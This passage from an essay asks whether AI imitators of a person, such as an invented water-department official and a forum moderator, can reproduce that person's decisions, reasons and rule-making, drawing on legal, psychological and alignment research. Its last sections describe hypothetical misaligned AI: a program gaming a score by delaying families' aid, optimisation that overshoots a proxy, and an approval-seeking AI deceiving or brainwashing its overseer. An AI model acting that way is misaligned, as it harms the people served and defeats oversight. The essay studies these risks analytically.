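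People often found the simulated questions realistic, and the questions covered most of the legal issues raised in the real arguments. But the coverage test counted issues raised by any of the justices, so a simulator could do well even if it attributed Alito's questions to Sotomayor. Zhang and colleagues also found that the models asked too few kinds of question and were too agreeable. They tested for agreeableness by having lawyers in the simulation do things that a real justice would challenge, such as arguing against their own client.

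A lawyer can get useful practice from a simulator of the justices' questions even if it mixes up the justices. To test whether it had learned one justice's reasoning, researchers would have to compare each question simulated for that justice with what the justice later asked, and check whether it matched better than the questions simulated for the other eight.

### Training a model to explain choices

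Outside the courts, researchers have trained a model to write an explanation before it makes a prediction. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, used choices between gambles, such as $27 for certain against a 90% chance of $25 and a 10% chance of $92. The model wrote out some reasoning and then predicted what percentage of people would choose each option. Its main reward was

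reward = 1 − |predicted share choosing B − actual share choosing B|

If the model predicted that 60% of people would choose B and the real figure was 71%, its reward was 1 − 0.11 = 0.89. The model wrote 12 answers to each problem, and training made the answers with above-average rewards more likely. The model also got a small reward for using the right format, but none for a correct explanation. The idea was that good explanations would lead to good predictions, so rewarding the predictions would improve the explanations too.

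After training, the model often calculated the average payoff of each gamble and discussed people's dislike of risk. Its predictions were typically off by about 12 percentage points. Two versions trained to predict without explaining, one of them by the method used for Centaur, were about as accurate. So the explanations did not reduce accuracy, but they were not necessary for it.

Zhu and colleagues then replaced the human choices with artificial ones that always favoured the gamble with the higher average payoff. The model's explanations changed to focus on comparing payoffs, which is good evidence that they respond to the data. But the model still occasionally mentioned dislike of risk, which had played no part in the artificial choices. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this may be because the prompt still described the choices as human.

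A smaller model didn't learn to calculate the payoffs, and it made worse predictions when it had to explain its predictions. The same small model did about as well as the larger one when it was trained to predict without explaining. A model can therefore predict people's choices without being able to explain them sensibly.

The method would need changes to work on Pettifer. It explains what share of a group will choose an option, but if 71% choose it, they may have reasoned in several different ways. Zhu and colleagues also think this kind of training mostly brings out theories that the language model already contains. They doubt that a model trained before psychologists developed prospect theory, an influential account of how people treat gains and losses, would have discovered it this way. If Pettifer has a rule of her own that nobody has written about, the model might explain her decisions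 with a more familiar rule that fits them nearly as well.

### When the stated reasons are not the real ones

Training a model on a person's written reasons assumes that those reasons are worth learning. An experiment by the legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn, described in *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026), gives reason to doubt this. In the experiment, 31 US federal judges decided an appeal based on a real war-crimes case. The defendant had supplied an army that committed atrocities, and the legal question was whether he could be guilty without having directed his help specifically towards the crimes.

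Some judges read about a Croat defendant who deeply regretted the violence and later became vice-chairman of a reconciliation commission. The others read about a Serb defendant who showed no remorse and publicly ridiculed the tribunal. The judges were about 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the conviction of the unsympathetic defendant. When they explained their decisions in a short paragraph, they wrote about precedent, the statute and occasionally policy, but none mentioned sympathy.

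With only 31 judges, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 61 points. The two defendants also had different nationalities, so sympathy may not be the whole explanation. Posner and Saran point out that a judge could think remorse was legally relevant, as evidence of the defendant's intent. But if that were their reason, at least some of the judges would probably have said so.

Posner and Saran conclude that training a model on published opinions would be unlikely to teach it about sympathy, because the opinions don't mention sympathy. The model might still learn that remorseful defendants do better, since decisions can contain evidence of an influence that the written reasons leave out. If Pettifer refuses rude applicants and always writes "insufficient documentation", an imitator that treated her explanations as accurate could understand her less well than one that saw only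 her decisions.

Judges also have reasons not to write down everything that influenced them. An opinion has to justify a result in terms the law accepts, and an opinion for the Court has to satisfy the other justices who sign it. Law clerks often write the first draft. A model that learned to write excellent opinions might have learned how judges justify decisions without learning how they reach them.

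People can also be sincerely wrong about their reasons. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made the classic case for this in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, people compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked whether it had affected their choice, nearly everyone said it had not.

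Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their behaviour with general theories about why people do things, even when they seem to be remembering what went through their minds. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this in *Verbal Reports About Causal Influences on Social Judgments* (1977). Participants judged a job applicant from her file, and the researchers varied details such as whether she was attractive or had spilled coffee during her interview. Participants did poorly at reporting how these details had affected their judgments, except their judgments of her intelligence. Their reports closely matched the guesses of people who had never seen the file and were asked how such details would affect someone's judgment.

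This is a problem for tests that compare an imitator's explanations with the person's. A language model is trained on text containing many common theories about why people do things. Its explanation could match Pettifer's because both repeat what people usually say about such decisions, and both could be wrong.

Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller argued in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* (1978) that Nisbett and Wilson had gone too far, because in many of the experiments each participant saw only one version of the situation. The researchers could see the effect by comparing groups, but the participants had nothing to compare. The same applies to the federal judges. Each read about only one defendant, so a judge who read about the Serb could not easily know what he or she would have decided about the Croat.

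Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*, explained the stocking choices differently. People may have looked at the pairs in order and tended to prefer the latest pair when it seemed no worse than the one before. They would then end up choosing the last pair without treating its position as a reason, so they would have been right to deny that it was one.

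*Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), by Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, is the most useful reply for building imitators. It argues that people can report quite accurately what they are thinking about while they do a task, but that their reports become unreliable when they have to remember their thoughts later or infer why they did something. On this view, a recording of Pettifer talking to herself as she works through a file ("two people, but that's a lot of water") would be better evidence of how she decides than the explanation she writes at the end. It would still miss anything she does too automatically to put into words.

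### Watching the decision and editing the case

Researchers can also observe a decision without relying on what the person says about it. Process tracing records what someone does before making a choice, such as which information they look at, in what order and for how long. In *Task Complexity and Contingent Processing in Decision Making* (1976), John Payne had people choose between apartments. To learn an apartment's rent, noise level or other features, they had to turn over a card for each one.

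When Payne's participants chose between two apartments, they tended to look up the same information about both. With more apartments, they often ruled some out after seeing only one or two features. A weighted sum might predict many of the same choices, but calculating it requires every feature's value, and the participants had never seen some of those values.

The department could do something similar by keeping Pettifer's files on a computer that logged which documents she opened. This would show that she reads the meter record first and often refuses a request without opening the letter. It would not show how she used a document she opened, since people can look at something and ignore it. Knowing about the log might also make her more thorough than usual. But the log could rule out some explanations. For example, a letter's tone could not have affected her if she never opened it.

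An imitator could take the same test. It would have to request documents one at a time instead of receiving the whole file, and the department could compare its requests with hers. An imitator that reached her answers after opening different documents would have low process fidelity, even if its explanations sounded like her.

Edited cases instead test whether a particular fact affects the decision, because the researcher changes only that fact. Spamann and Klöhn's experiment used this method and detected an influence of sympathy that none of the judges had reported. Each judge saw only one version of the case, so the experiment measured an average effect and can't show which judges were affected.

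To study one person, the department would need many edited files. Suppose it gave Pettifer 100 old requests to decide, 50 with the letter rewritten to be rude and 50 with it rewritten to be polite. If she granted about half the requests, the difference in approval rates between the two groups would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. The test would reveal a strong reaction to rudeness but could easily miss a mild one. Showing her both versions of the same file, several weeks apart, would be more precise as long as she didn't recognise them.

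Edited cases can also show that an imitator is getting closer to people's answers for the wrong reason. Posner and Saran gave the war-crimes appeal to GPT-4o, a model released in 2024, in four versions that varied the defendant and the precedent. At first, its decisions did not depend on how sympathetic the defendant was. They then tried to make it behave more like the judges by asking it to predict the votes of 25 federal judges. It predicted 17 or 18 votes to uphold the conviction in every version.

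Next, they told GPT-4o that sympathy influences real judges and instructed it to take sympathy into account. The average gap between its rate of upholding convictions and the judges' rate fell from 21 percentage points to 18, the smallest they achieved. But there was still no detectable difference in how the model treated the two defendants. The gap narrowed because precedent no longer had a clear effect on the model's decisions. Its explanations often mentioned the sympathetic defendant's work for reconciliation, then dismissed it as irrelevant. Someone who looked only at the overall gap would have thought the instruction helped, and someone who searched the explanations for mentions of sympathy might have too.

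### Separating Pettifer's reasoning from her style

The department could find out whether Pettifer's explanations teach an imitator anything by training three versions. The first would be trained on her files without the explanations, and the second on the files with them. The third would also be trained with the explanations, but shuffled so that each grant had the explanation from another grant and each refusal had one from another refusal. The third version's training data would contain the same sentences in her style, but they would no longer fit the facts of each case.

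All three would then predict her decisions on new files. If the second did no better than the third, it would have learned from the explanations how she writes and perhaps which phrases go with a refusal, but nothing useful about how she connects facts to decisions. If it did clearly better, it would have learned something from her reasons. The department should include many difficult files, since all three versions would probably get the easy ones right.

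The department could also hold back some of her explanations from training and ask the second version which consideration decided each of those cases. It should compare the score with the score from always giving her most common reason. The most informative files would be those where the obvious reason was present but she gave another, such as one in which a family had a newborn but she granted their request because of a billing error.

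A good score on this test would show that the imitator could predict what Pettifer says about her decisions. The department would have to edit the facts to find out whether the imitator had also learned what affects those decisions. If the imitator grants a request and its stated reason is the billing error, the department could correct the error in the file but leave in the mention of the newborn. An imitator that still grants the request wasn't relying on the error alone, despite its explanation. But Pettifer might also grant it because of the newborn, so the department should compare the imitator's decision with hers on the same edited file.

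Across many such edits, an imitator that had learned her reasoning would change its decision on the same edits as she did and no others, even when an edit changed a fact that neither of them had mentioned. Imitating her style would not be enough to match her, because her old files do not contain her decisions on the edited ones. The department would have to collect those decisions before she retired.

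## Can an imitator make rules as the person did?

If an imitator changed its decisions on exactly the same edited files as Pettifer, that would show it can decide requests as she does. But whoever replaces her will also have to write rules. She has written only about four, which is too few to train on, so an imitator would have to base new rules on her ordinary decisions or on what its language model has already learned about rules in general. It might write good rules that way, but it would be much harder to establish whether she would have written the same ones, or why anyone should obey them.

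### Four kinds of work with a rule

When a household sends in a plumber's invoice for a burst pipe, Pettifer only has to apply her rule cancelling the extra charge. But if a washing-machine hose splits and floods a kitchen, she has to extend the rule, because a hose is not quite a pipe and she wasn't thinking about hoses when she wrote it.

Making the rule was a different task. Pettifer had to see that separate requests had something in common and decide to settle all future ones in advance. She may also have to repeal the rule one day, as she partly did when she narrowed it to occupied homes. Suppose the city installs meters that shut off the water when they detect a leak, and most of the large bills then come from people who have switched off this feature. The rule would now reward them for doing so, and someone would have to notice that it no longer does any good and withdraw it.

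The files contain many cases where she applied a rule and probably some where she extended one, though nobody labelled them. When she repeals a rule, the only trace may be that she starts refusing requests she used to grant. An analyst could easily mistake that for a change in how she weighs different factors.

### Twenty removals and a polite advertisement

Another invented case shows why a record of how someone has applied rules is a poor guide to the next rule they would make. Ines Marlow moderates an online forum for beekeepers. In the past year she has removed twenty posts, each of which insulted a beginner who then stopped visiting. None of the posts she left up insulted anyone or drove anyone away. Her record fits both the rule "remove insults" and the rule "remove what drives newcomers away".

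Then somebody connects a language model to the forum. It posts 300 courteous replies a day, all recommending one brand of hive. Beginners can no longer find answers from real beekeepers, so they leave. A moderator would keep these posts under the rule "remove insults" but delete them under "remove what drives newcomers away."

More data of the same kind would not help. Evidence changes the odds between two explanations by the ratio of how well they predicted it:

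odds after the record = odds before × P(record | "remove insults") / P(record | "remove what drives newcomers away")

Both rules predict every post Marlow removed and every post she left up, so both probabilities are 1 and the odds between the rules don't change, even after 2,000 similar removals. An imitator trained on the record would probably keep the advertisements, because the text of a post shows whether it is insulting but not whether a beginner later left. That choice would result from what the training data happened to include, so it would not be evidence about Marlow's reasoning.

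The forum's owners could ask Marlow, but she may never have thought about it. Once she does, she might reject both rules and ban automated posts, or limit everyone to five posts a day. Her choice could depend on facts that the twenty removals don't include, such as how much time she has and whether some members use AI to write in a language they don't speak well.

### Why past applications never fix a rule

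Philosophers have a more general version of this problem. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who has learned to continue a series by adding 2. The pupil does this correctly up to 1,000, then writes 1,004, 1,008 and 1,012, and insists that this is going on in the same way. Saul Kripke made the puzzle sharper in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose someone has never added a number as large as 57. Kripke defined a strange operation called "quus":

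x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise

All the person's past sums fit both addition and quus, so they don't show which one the person meant. Asked for 68 plus 57, the person should answer 125 if they meant addition all along and 5 if they meant quus.

Kripke argued that even if the person would say 125, this doesn't prove they meant addition, because people also tend to make mistakes. Someone who regularly forgets to carry a digit would give wrong answers while still meaning addition. What people would do can therefore differ from what their rule requires, so even Christiano's complete table would not show which of Marlow's removals misapplied her own rule.

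Kripke's puzzle applies to people as much as to machines, so it is not an objection to imitators in particular. In practice, nearly everyone does new sums the same way, and a language model trained on human writing would too. Marlow's case is harder because both rules are ordinary, and sensible moderators could disagree about which to adopt.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that rule-makers cannot foresee every case, and that this leaves their aims unsettled as well as their rules. Suppose a town bans vehicles from its park. The ban clearly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. The town had decided that quiet mattered more than drivers' convenience, but had not considered whether quiet mattered more than a child's fun. When the toy car turns up, someone has to choose between the two, and the choice makes the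 town's aim more definite.

If Hart is right, Marlow may have had no hidden rule about advertisements for an imitator to discover. The imitator could predict her choice, but she would still have to make it.

### Inferring written principles from choices

Researchers have tried several ways to turn a person's choices into readable rules. Blass's *Observing the Effects of Automating the Judicial System with Behavioral Equivalence* describes decades of this work in AI and law. One family of programs, called HYPO, represents each past case as a set of factors that researchers consider legally important. It finds the past case that shares the most factors with the new one and proposes the same outcome. Then it finds the most similar case with the opposite outcome and generates an argument that the differences matter. Another model, by John Horty, extracts rules from past cases and weighs them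 to decide which should govern a new case.

HYPO depends on people to choose the factors. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to do this. The model is given pairs of texts, with a record of which one a person preferred, and suggests principles that could explain each preference. The program groups similar suggestions and tests them by having a language model apply each principle to the pairs. It keeps the principles that best reproduce the person's choices in a short written list called a constitution.

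Such a method would not solve Marlow's problem, because both of her possible rules reproduce her record perfectly. But it would help her see the problem, because she could read the two principles, cross one out, or ask the program to search for posts on which they disagree. Pettifer might find "refuse rude applicants" on her list and be appalled. Being able to read the rules is an advantage over using an imitator whose rules are spread across billions of numbers.

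Reading the list may also change the reasoning it describes. If Marlow approves "remove what drives newcomers away", it becomes her rule from then on, even if she had only been reacting to insults before. Nobody could then be certain whether the method had discovered her rule or helped her make it.

### Judging a rule by the argument for it

Perhaps none of this matters as long as the imitator writes good rules. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh takes roughly this view in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), arguing that people should evaluate an AI judge by its results, not by how it reaches them. He expects that an AI judge would have to write opinions explaining its decisions, because verdicts alone would not be credible.

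Volokh proposes a blind competition in which a program and, say, ten average human performers carry out the same ten tasks. A panel of experts assesses the results without knowing which are the program's. For legal questions, the panel judges which opinions are most persuasive. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average of the people it might replace. Volokh would start with programs that draft opinions for judges. If judges consistently adopted the drafts, he would let the program decide cases itself, and eventually let it develop the law as well as apply it.

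Volokh's approach has the merit of treating people and machines alike. The experiment on sympathy for a war-crimes defendant suggests that human judges' opinions can leave out what influenced them, yet people still obey their rulings. If the water department just wants competent rules, a test like Volokh's is a reasonable place to start.

But a panel reads a rule on the day someone writes it, and many faults appear later. Pettifer's original burst-pipe rule would have persuaded almost anyone until landlords started claiming for empty buildings. A fair test would have to run for a year or two and include the fixes made to the rules.

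A rule can also be persuasive without being the one a particular person would have made. A panel might find a ban on automated posts and a limit of five posts a day equally convincing. A program that proposed either would pass Volokh's test. That is fine for hiring a new moderator, but it doesn't show that the program has copied Marlow.

### Why departures from a rule matter

People often discover that a rule needs changing when somebody declines to follow it, so it matters whether language models ever decline. In their war-crimes experiment, Posner and Saran compared GPT-4o with judges and with 91 law students who had decided the same appeal. The students, like GPT-4o, tended to follow precedent and ignore whether the defendant was sympathetic. GPT-4o differed most clearly from the judges when precedent supported the conviction but the defendant was sympathetic. It upheld the conviction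 in all 25 runs, while the judges upheld it only 40% of the time.

GPT-4o could describe other ways of judging. Posner and Saran gave it Lon Fuller's *The Case of the Speluncean Explorers* (1949), in which five fictional judges with different philosophies disagree about trapped explorers who killed and ate a companion. GPT-4o predicted that two of the five would uphold the war-crimes conviction, two would reverse it and one would abstain. But when the researchers told it to adopt each philosophy and decide the appeal itself, it upheld the conviction every time. As a "legal realist", who is supposed to consider a decision's social consequences, it cited those consequences to defend the existing rule.

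Posner and Saran then repeated the original experiment 14 times with other models and settings. In 12 runs the decisions were closer to the students' than to the judges', though a few newer models showed some sympathy.

In their second experiment, Posner and Saran (2026, *Silicon Formalism*) gave GPT-5 a more ordinary case, a dispute that 61 US federal judges had already decided in an experiment by Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann. A passenger had suffered $750,000 worth of pain, scarring and lost enjoyment of life in a car crash. Kansas law limited such damages to $250,000, and Nebraska law had no limit. The judges had to decide which state's law applied. Some were given a fixed rule, to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. Others had a looser standard, which favoured whichever state was most closely connected with the dispute. Klerman and Spamann took that to be the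 state where both people lived.

| Who decided | Decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| 61 federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

The most advanced models always followed the law as the designers defined it. Crootof's *“Cyborg Justice” and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In* (2019) argued that AI was particularly ill-suited to applying rules and balancing values. The claim about applying rules is out of date, because that now seems to be what these models do best.

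The judges' departures had a pattern, even though their 52% is close to what chance would produce. Sympathy for one side or the other made no clear difference this time, but the judges tended to avoid the limit on damages. They should have applied it in 46% of their cases and did so in 31%. The shortfall was larger under the loose standard (17 percentage points) than under the fixed rule (8 points). Posner and Saran think that many judges found it unjust to deny an injured person full compensation, and that the standard gave them room to act on this.

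Some of the departures may have been mistakes, such as mixing up where the passenger lived, since the judges had only 50 minutes. Others may have followed the standard after all. Posner and Saran doubt that it always points to the state where both people lived, and one judge gave several sensible reasons for choosing the other state.

The judges took part in the experiment in 2017 and 2018. In 2019 the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the limit because it violated the right to a jury trial, and courts in a number of other states have rejected similar limits. GPT-5's perfect score therefore measures obedience to a rule that the state's highest court soon rejected. The court's decision doesn't prove that the judges in the experiment were right, because they had no power to repeal Kansas law and most of their opinions did not mention the effect of the limit. Quietly avoiding a rule helps one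 person, but a judge who openly explains why the rule is unjust gives other courts an argument they can accept or reject, and the law can change as a result.

These experiments used general-purpose models, none trained on a particular judge's decisions. A model fine-tuned on the decisions of a judge who disliked the limit could learn to avoid it too. But the usual way of building imitators tends to lose unusual decisions. Suppose the burst-pipe rule began when Pettifer granted relief to three households whose incomes were too high to qualify. A formula fitted to her files would smooth out those three grants as noise, as Goldberg's formulas did with his clinicians' lapses, even though the grants were the start of a new rule.

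### Learning from how a rule turns out

The people who make rules also change with experience. Re and Solow-Niederman, in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (2019), argue that AI will push courts towards "codified justice", which favours standard answers over discretion. They also warn that AI could stop the law from changing. Human judges grow older, have experiences that no lawmaker planned, and eventually retire and are replaced. They note, for example, that the US Supreme Court seemed to change its views after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and again after the public learned about the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib. An AI judge might keep applying the views reflected in its training data.

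Re and Solow-Niederman consider regular updates to the program as a remedy, but they point out that people would have to agree on how it should respond to an event like Abu Ghraib. A human judge responds without waiting for such an agreement.

The AI researcher Steven Byrnes thinks imitation has a deeper limit. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), he imagines training an imitator, the way language models are trained, to copy a program that teaches itself the video game Breakout over a million steps. The imitator is trained on the whole process, and then its builders freeze its internal numbers. Byrnes expects that it could not go on improving as the original did. The original learned by repeatedly changing its own numbers, and the imitator would have to reproduce the effect of all those changes without changing any of its own. Only an ideal imitator with unlimited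 computing power could do that.

Byrnes applies this to an ordinary person called Joe. A language model can imitate Joe as he is today, or as he would be after a month of studying an unfamiliar branch of mathematics. According to Byrnes, it cannot imitate Joe's learning during that month, at least not well enough to spend years building a new field.

Commenters on the post disagreed with Byrnes. One pointed out that a model can write notes to itself, such as where to look the next time a certain bug appears, and that reinforcement learning could train it to write more useful ones. Byrnes answered that notes help only a reader who can understand them. He predicted that a model trained on text from before linear algebra existed could never build on a linear algebra textbook placed in its prompt. The commenter thought a model might learn to explain new ideas to itself step by step. Nobody had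 tried the experiment. Another commenter mentioned new methods for quickly turning documents into changes in a model's internal numbers. Byrnes doubted that these amounted to full continual learning, but he left open whether some other system could achieve it. He claimed that the learning would then come from the added training procedure, not from imitation.

An imitator could come up with a new rule. AI systems now prove new theorems, which is far harder than detecting that landlords are claiming for empty buildings. A model that kept notes on the year's claims would probably detect that pattern.

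Byrnes's distinction also matters because, if an imitator learns through a procedure that engineers have added, the engineers decide what counts as a lesson. Faced with the landlords' claims, someone other than Pettifer might have asked for proof of heating, capped the payments or scrapped the rule. An imitator rewarded for low spending would tend to scrap it, while one rewarded for few complaints might keep paying the landlords. Although both would have started as copies of Pettifer and would be learning from experience, neither would be learning what she would have learned.

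Before Pettifer retires, the department could collect some evidence about how she learns. It could show her a dozen invented rules, each with a report of what went wrong in its first year, and record how she would repair them. If the imitator's repairs matched hers more closely than they matched a colleague's, it would have learned something about how she revises rules. The test would cover only the kinds of failure the department had thought of, and only how Pettifer repaired rules before she retired.

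### How a perfect copy changes the system around it

Even if the imitator gave exactly the answers Pettifer would have given, not everything else would stay the same. Computer scientists call two systems behaviourally equivalent if they produce the same outputs from the same inputs. Blass points out that equivalence depends on who is observing and what they can see. A child who takes a clean glass from the cupboard can't tell whether a parent washed it by hand or used the dishwasher, but the parent can.

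Blass argues that scholars who want to automate courts look mainly at legal decisions and the reasoning behind them, and so miss the effects on everyone else. In 1984 the US Congress limited judges' discretion to make criminal sentences more uniform. Defendants and prosecutors adjusted to the new sentences, and most defendants ended up taking plea deals instead of going to trial. When some states limited payments for pain and suffering in medical malpractice cases, lawyers found new ways to calculate economic losses.

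Pettifer's applicants would adjust too, so the imitator would receive different requests from the ones it was trained on. A landlord who would never have dared to send her forty versions of the same letter could send them to a program overnight and keep the one that worked. The imitator would also not hear some of the gossip that used to prompt her rules, such as a plumber mentioning unheated buildings when he saw her in the corridor.

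Blass concludes that no replacement can be equivalent to everyone who cares about the courts. Taken alone, this is a weak objection to imitators, because a human successor would change things too. Blass does not use it as a reason to avoid all change. But it means we can't tell from an imitator's accuracy on Pettifer's old files how well its rules would work once people knew a program was writing them.

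### Whose rule would it be?

Suppose Marlow has left the forum, and her imitator bans automated posts. The ban works well. A member whose account was blocked under the ban asks why they should accept it, and the owners reply that Marlow would probably have done the same. Their reply predicts what Marlow would have done without giving the member a reason to accept the ban.

*John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (Afrouzi, 2024) makes a similar argument against AI judges. A program that accurately predicted a good judge's decisions would still be relying on correlations in legal texts, which Afrouzi argues can't supply the kind of rationale a valid decision needs. Paar (2026) argues instead that AI lacks the evaluative skills and the understanding of society that judging requires. Better models could overcome that objection, but Afrouzi's would apply even to a perfect predictor.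 Afrouzi's objection is weaker, though, when a person decides whether to adopt the program's rule. If an imitator drafts a ban and gives a good argument for it, the forum's owners can examine the argument and adopt it as their own, however the program came up with it.

A rule also has to be adopted to have authority, however closely the imitator that wrote it resembles Marlow or Pettifer. People followed the burst-pipe rule because the city had given Pettifer the job. Her superiors could overrule her, applicants could complain to her, and the city could dismiss her. Posner and Saran doubt that voters would accept being judged by a machine they could not influence through appointments. A city council could vote to let the imitator make rules, but the council would then be responsible for them. The imitator's likeness to Pettifer might be a good reason to trust its drafts, but they would not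 be hers, since she never considered them and might have hated them.

Re and Solow-Niederman discuss an arrangement in which people make the rules and machines apply them. In the water department, the imitator could handle the plumbers' invoices and pass the washing-machine hoses to an official, but it would first have to recognise that the hoses were a new kind of case. Applying a rule and extending it are not always easy to tell apart. Marlow's imitator could check 300 polite posts a day, find no insults in any of them, and never flag that her rule was not written for such posts.

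## Is an AI that imitates a trustworthy person itself trustworthy?

Imitation appeals to alignment researchers because it seems to limit how much damage an AI system could do. A system rewarded for results may find ways of getting them that no decent person would consider. A good copy of a decent person should do what that person would do, and decent people don't try to take over the world. Proposals for using this idea differ in how much of the person the AI has to copy.

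### A robot that copies only the failures

In *Against mimicry*, an essay on the website Arbital, Christiano examined the simplest version of an AI that imitates a person, a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do in its situation and does that. The copycat won't plot to seize power unless its user would.

Christiano thought three common objections to imitation were less serious than they look. The first is that a person is never in a machine's situation, but a person could operate the machine by remote control, and the copycat could predict their commands from the machine's sensor data. The second is that the person may be bad at the task, but they could do it with help from a simpler AI, and the copycat could imitate the two working together. The third is that predicting a person may seem a roundabout way to get work done, but a predictor can use ordinary tools, such as a planning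 algorithm to predict someone who plans.

The answer about remote control is too hasty, because the person at the controls may know things the sensors don't detect, just as the official who interviewed applicants knew things that weren't in the file.

The objection Christiano found decisive is that a machine usually can't do exactly what a person does. Suppose a person stacks some blocks in 3 seconds on 95% of tries and knocks them over on the other 5%. A robot can knock the blocks over just as the person does, but it needs 10 seconds to stack them. Because the person never stacks that slowly, a robot that always stacks the blocks never matches the person, while one that always knocks them over matches 5% of the time. By this measure and several others, the robot that always fails is the better mimic, even though its owner would rather it stacked the blocks, even slowly.

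An imitator of Pettifer that cannot use a telephone would have the same difficulty. When two people seem to be using enough water for six, it should leave the file for someone who can ring the household. Pettifer never left such a file for someone else, because she could ring them herself. An imitator that made only the kinds of decisions in her files would have to grant or refuse the request without that call.

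In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano suggested a partial solution: the person does the task in a way the machine can copy. A second program tries to tell the person and the machine apart, and both try to fool it, though the person must also do the task properly. For example, a person teaching a slow machine to stack objects would learn to stack them slowly. This works only for tasks that both can do in the same way, so a person who can only walk could not teach a robot that can only crawl to cross a room.

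This kind of imitation only requires the AI to match a person's decisions. It uses no value model that the AI could optimise, and Christiano found it reassuring that nobody trains the AI to achieve results in the world.

### What a maximiser would do with Pettifer's formula

According to Christiano, the obvious response to the robot's problem is to stop copying and maximise something, such as the person's values. A model of those values can become dangerous when it is maximised, because it is inferred from behaviour that cannot fully determine them.

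Pettifer's formula adds a point for each month a household is behind on its bill. If the department uses the formula to predict Pettifer's next decision, small errors do little harm. Suppose the department instead tells a capable program to maximize the total score of its grants. A household with one small child that is one month behind scores 4 and qualifies today. If the program holds the request for five months while the family falls further behind, the score rises to 9. The program could also gain points by persuading clinics to write notes for everyone.

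Pettifer counted arrears because they showed that a family was in trouble, and she would be horrified by a program that made the trouble worse. But she never delayed a request to raise its score, so a formula that rewards delay can still match every decision in her files.

Anything the formula leaves out is also at risk. It gives no points for sending a repair crew, so a program that controlled the whole budget would spend the repair money on grants. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) cites a general result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that, when resources are limited, maximising only some of the things a person cares about can be arbitrarily bad by that person's full values. The paper also describes experiments in which Gao and colleagues optimised a simplified score that was very similar to the real one at first. As optimisation continued, the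 real score rose and then fell. A test of the simplified score on ordinary behaviour would not have revealed the problem.

### Choosing the action a person would approve of

In *Approval directed agents*, Christiano proposed a different objective. For each possible action, the AI estimates how highly a person, whom he calls Hugh, would rate it after thinking about it at length, and then takes the action with the highest estimate. This allows the AI to do things Hugh never did, such as stacking blocks slowly. Hugh would give a low rating to holding back a poor family's request, so the AI would not do it as long as it predicted his rating correctly.

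The AI can estimate how Hugh would rate an action if he had several hours, assistants and powerful computers, so he doesn't have to rate every action himself. Even so, an action has to look good to both Hugh and the AI. At chess, the AI would play moves that Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the best ones. Christiano thought this kind of system would also fail more gently. If Hugh were apathetic and rated actions carelessly, the AI would do sloppy work, whereas an AI with the wrong goal might pursue it relentlessly and hide the problem.

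The ratings have to reflect how much is at stake. In Christiano's example, the AI thinks there is a 1% chance that a bridge will collapse, and it believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action a rating of 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting has 0.01, so the AI crosses. Suppose Hugh instead gives 0.995 to waiting at a bridge that turns out to be safe. The expected rating for waiting is then

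0.99 × 0.995 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.99505

This is higher than 0.99, so the AI waits.

An approval-directed AI therefore needs to match Hugh's values, but not his decisions or the steps he would take to do the task himself. It also needs a good model of how he judges actions, including actions nobody has tried. If it predicts his ratings using only a few weights, choosing the highest-rated action amounts to maximising a value model, and the AI may start delaying requests again. Christiano recognised that an AI might find actions that Hugh would rate highly only because he misunderstood them. He proposed making the AI's internal steps subject to Hugh's approval too, but was unsure whether anyone could build an intelligent system this way without giving it goals of its own.

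Christiano expected to reach powerful AI in stages, with each system helping people oversee a stronger one. Byrnes doubts that the training methods associated with this plan would ever produce very powerful AI, but in 2026 he defended the idea of approval direction by distinguishing two ways of seeking approval. An AI that maximises Hugh's future approval could get it by deceiving or brainwashing him, but one that judges its plans by what Hugh would think of them now would reject a plan to brainwash him, because he would be appalled by it.

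Byrnes thinks people sometimes work this way. Someone who takes pride in being honest because a person they admire values honesty would love that person's praise. But they are unlikely to try to win it by deception, because they can imagine what the person would think of that. The example makes it plausible that an intelligent system could work this way, though people do sometimes deceive their heroes, and the example doesn't show how to build such a system.

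Since no real Hugh could assess millions of plans, the AI would have to use a learned substitute for him. Byrnes points out that the substitute might differ from Hugh, and that it could not assess a plan based on science Hugh doesn't understand. This version also needs the substitute's values to match Hugh's. If the substitute were only a simple value model, it would approve any harmful plan that scored well, and a powerful AI would be good at finding such plans.

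### Could an imitator learn to plan without the person's limits?

Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, argued that because people plan, a flexible model trained to imitate them should learn something close to the planning behind their decisions. The model probably won't learn that planning exactly. If it learns to plan but gets the purpose or the limits wrong, it might pursue aims the person never had and do dangerous things to achieve them.

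Krueger gives the example of a person who plans only so far ahead, or who is satisfied once they have enough, and an AI that infers the same kind of planning without the limit. Suppose Pettifer saves part of her budget for the winter and never plans beyond it. An AI that imitates her might learn to save without learning when to stop, and turn families away now to prepare for droughts a century away.

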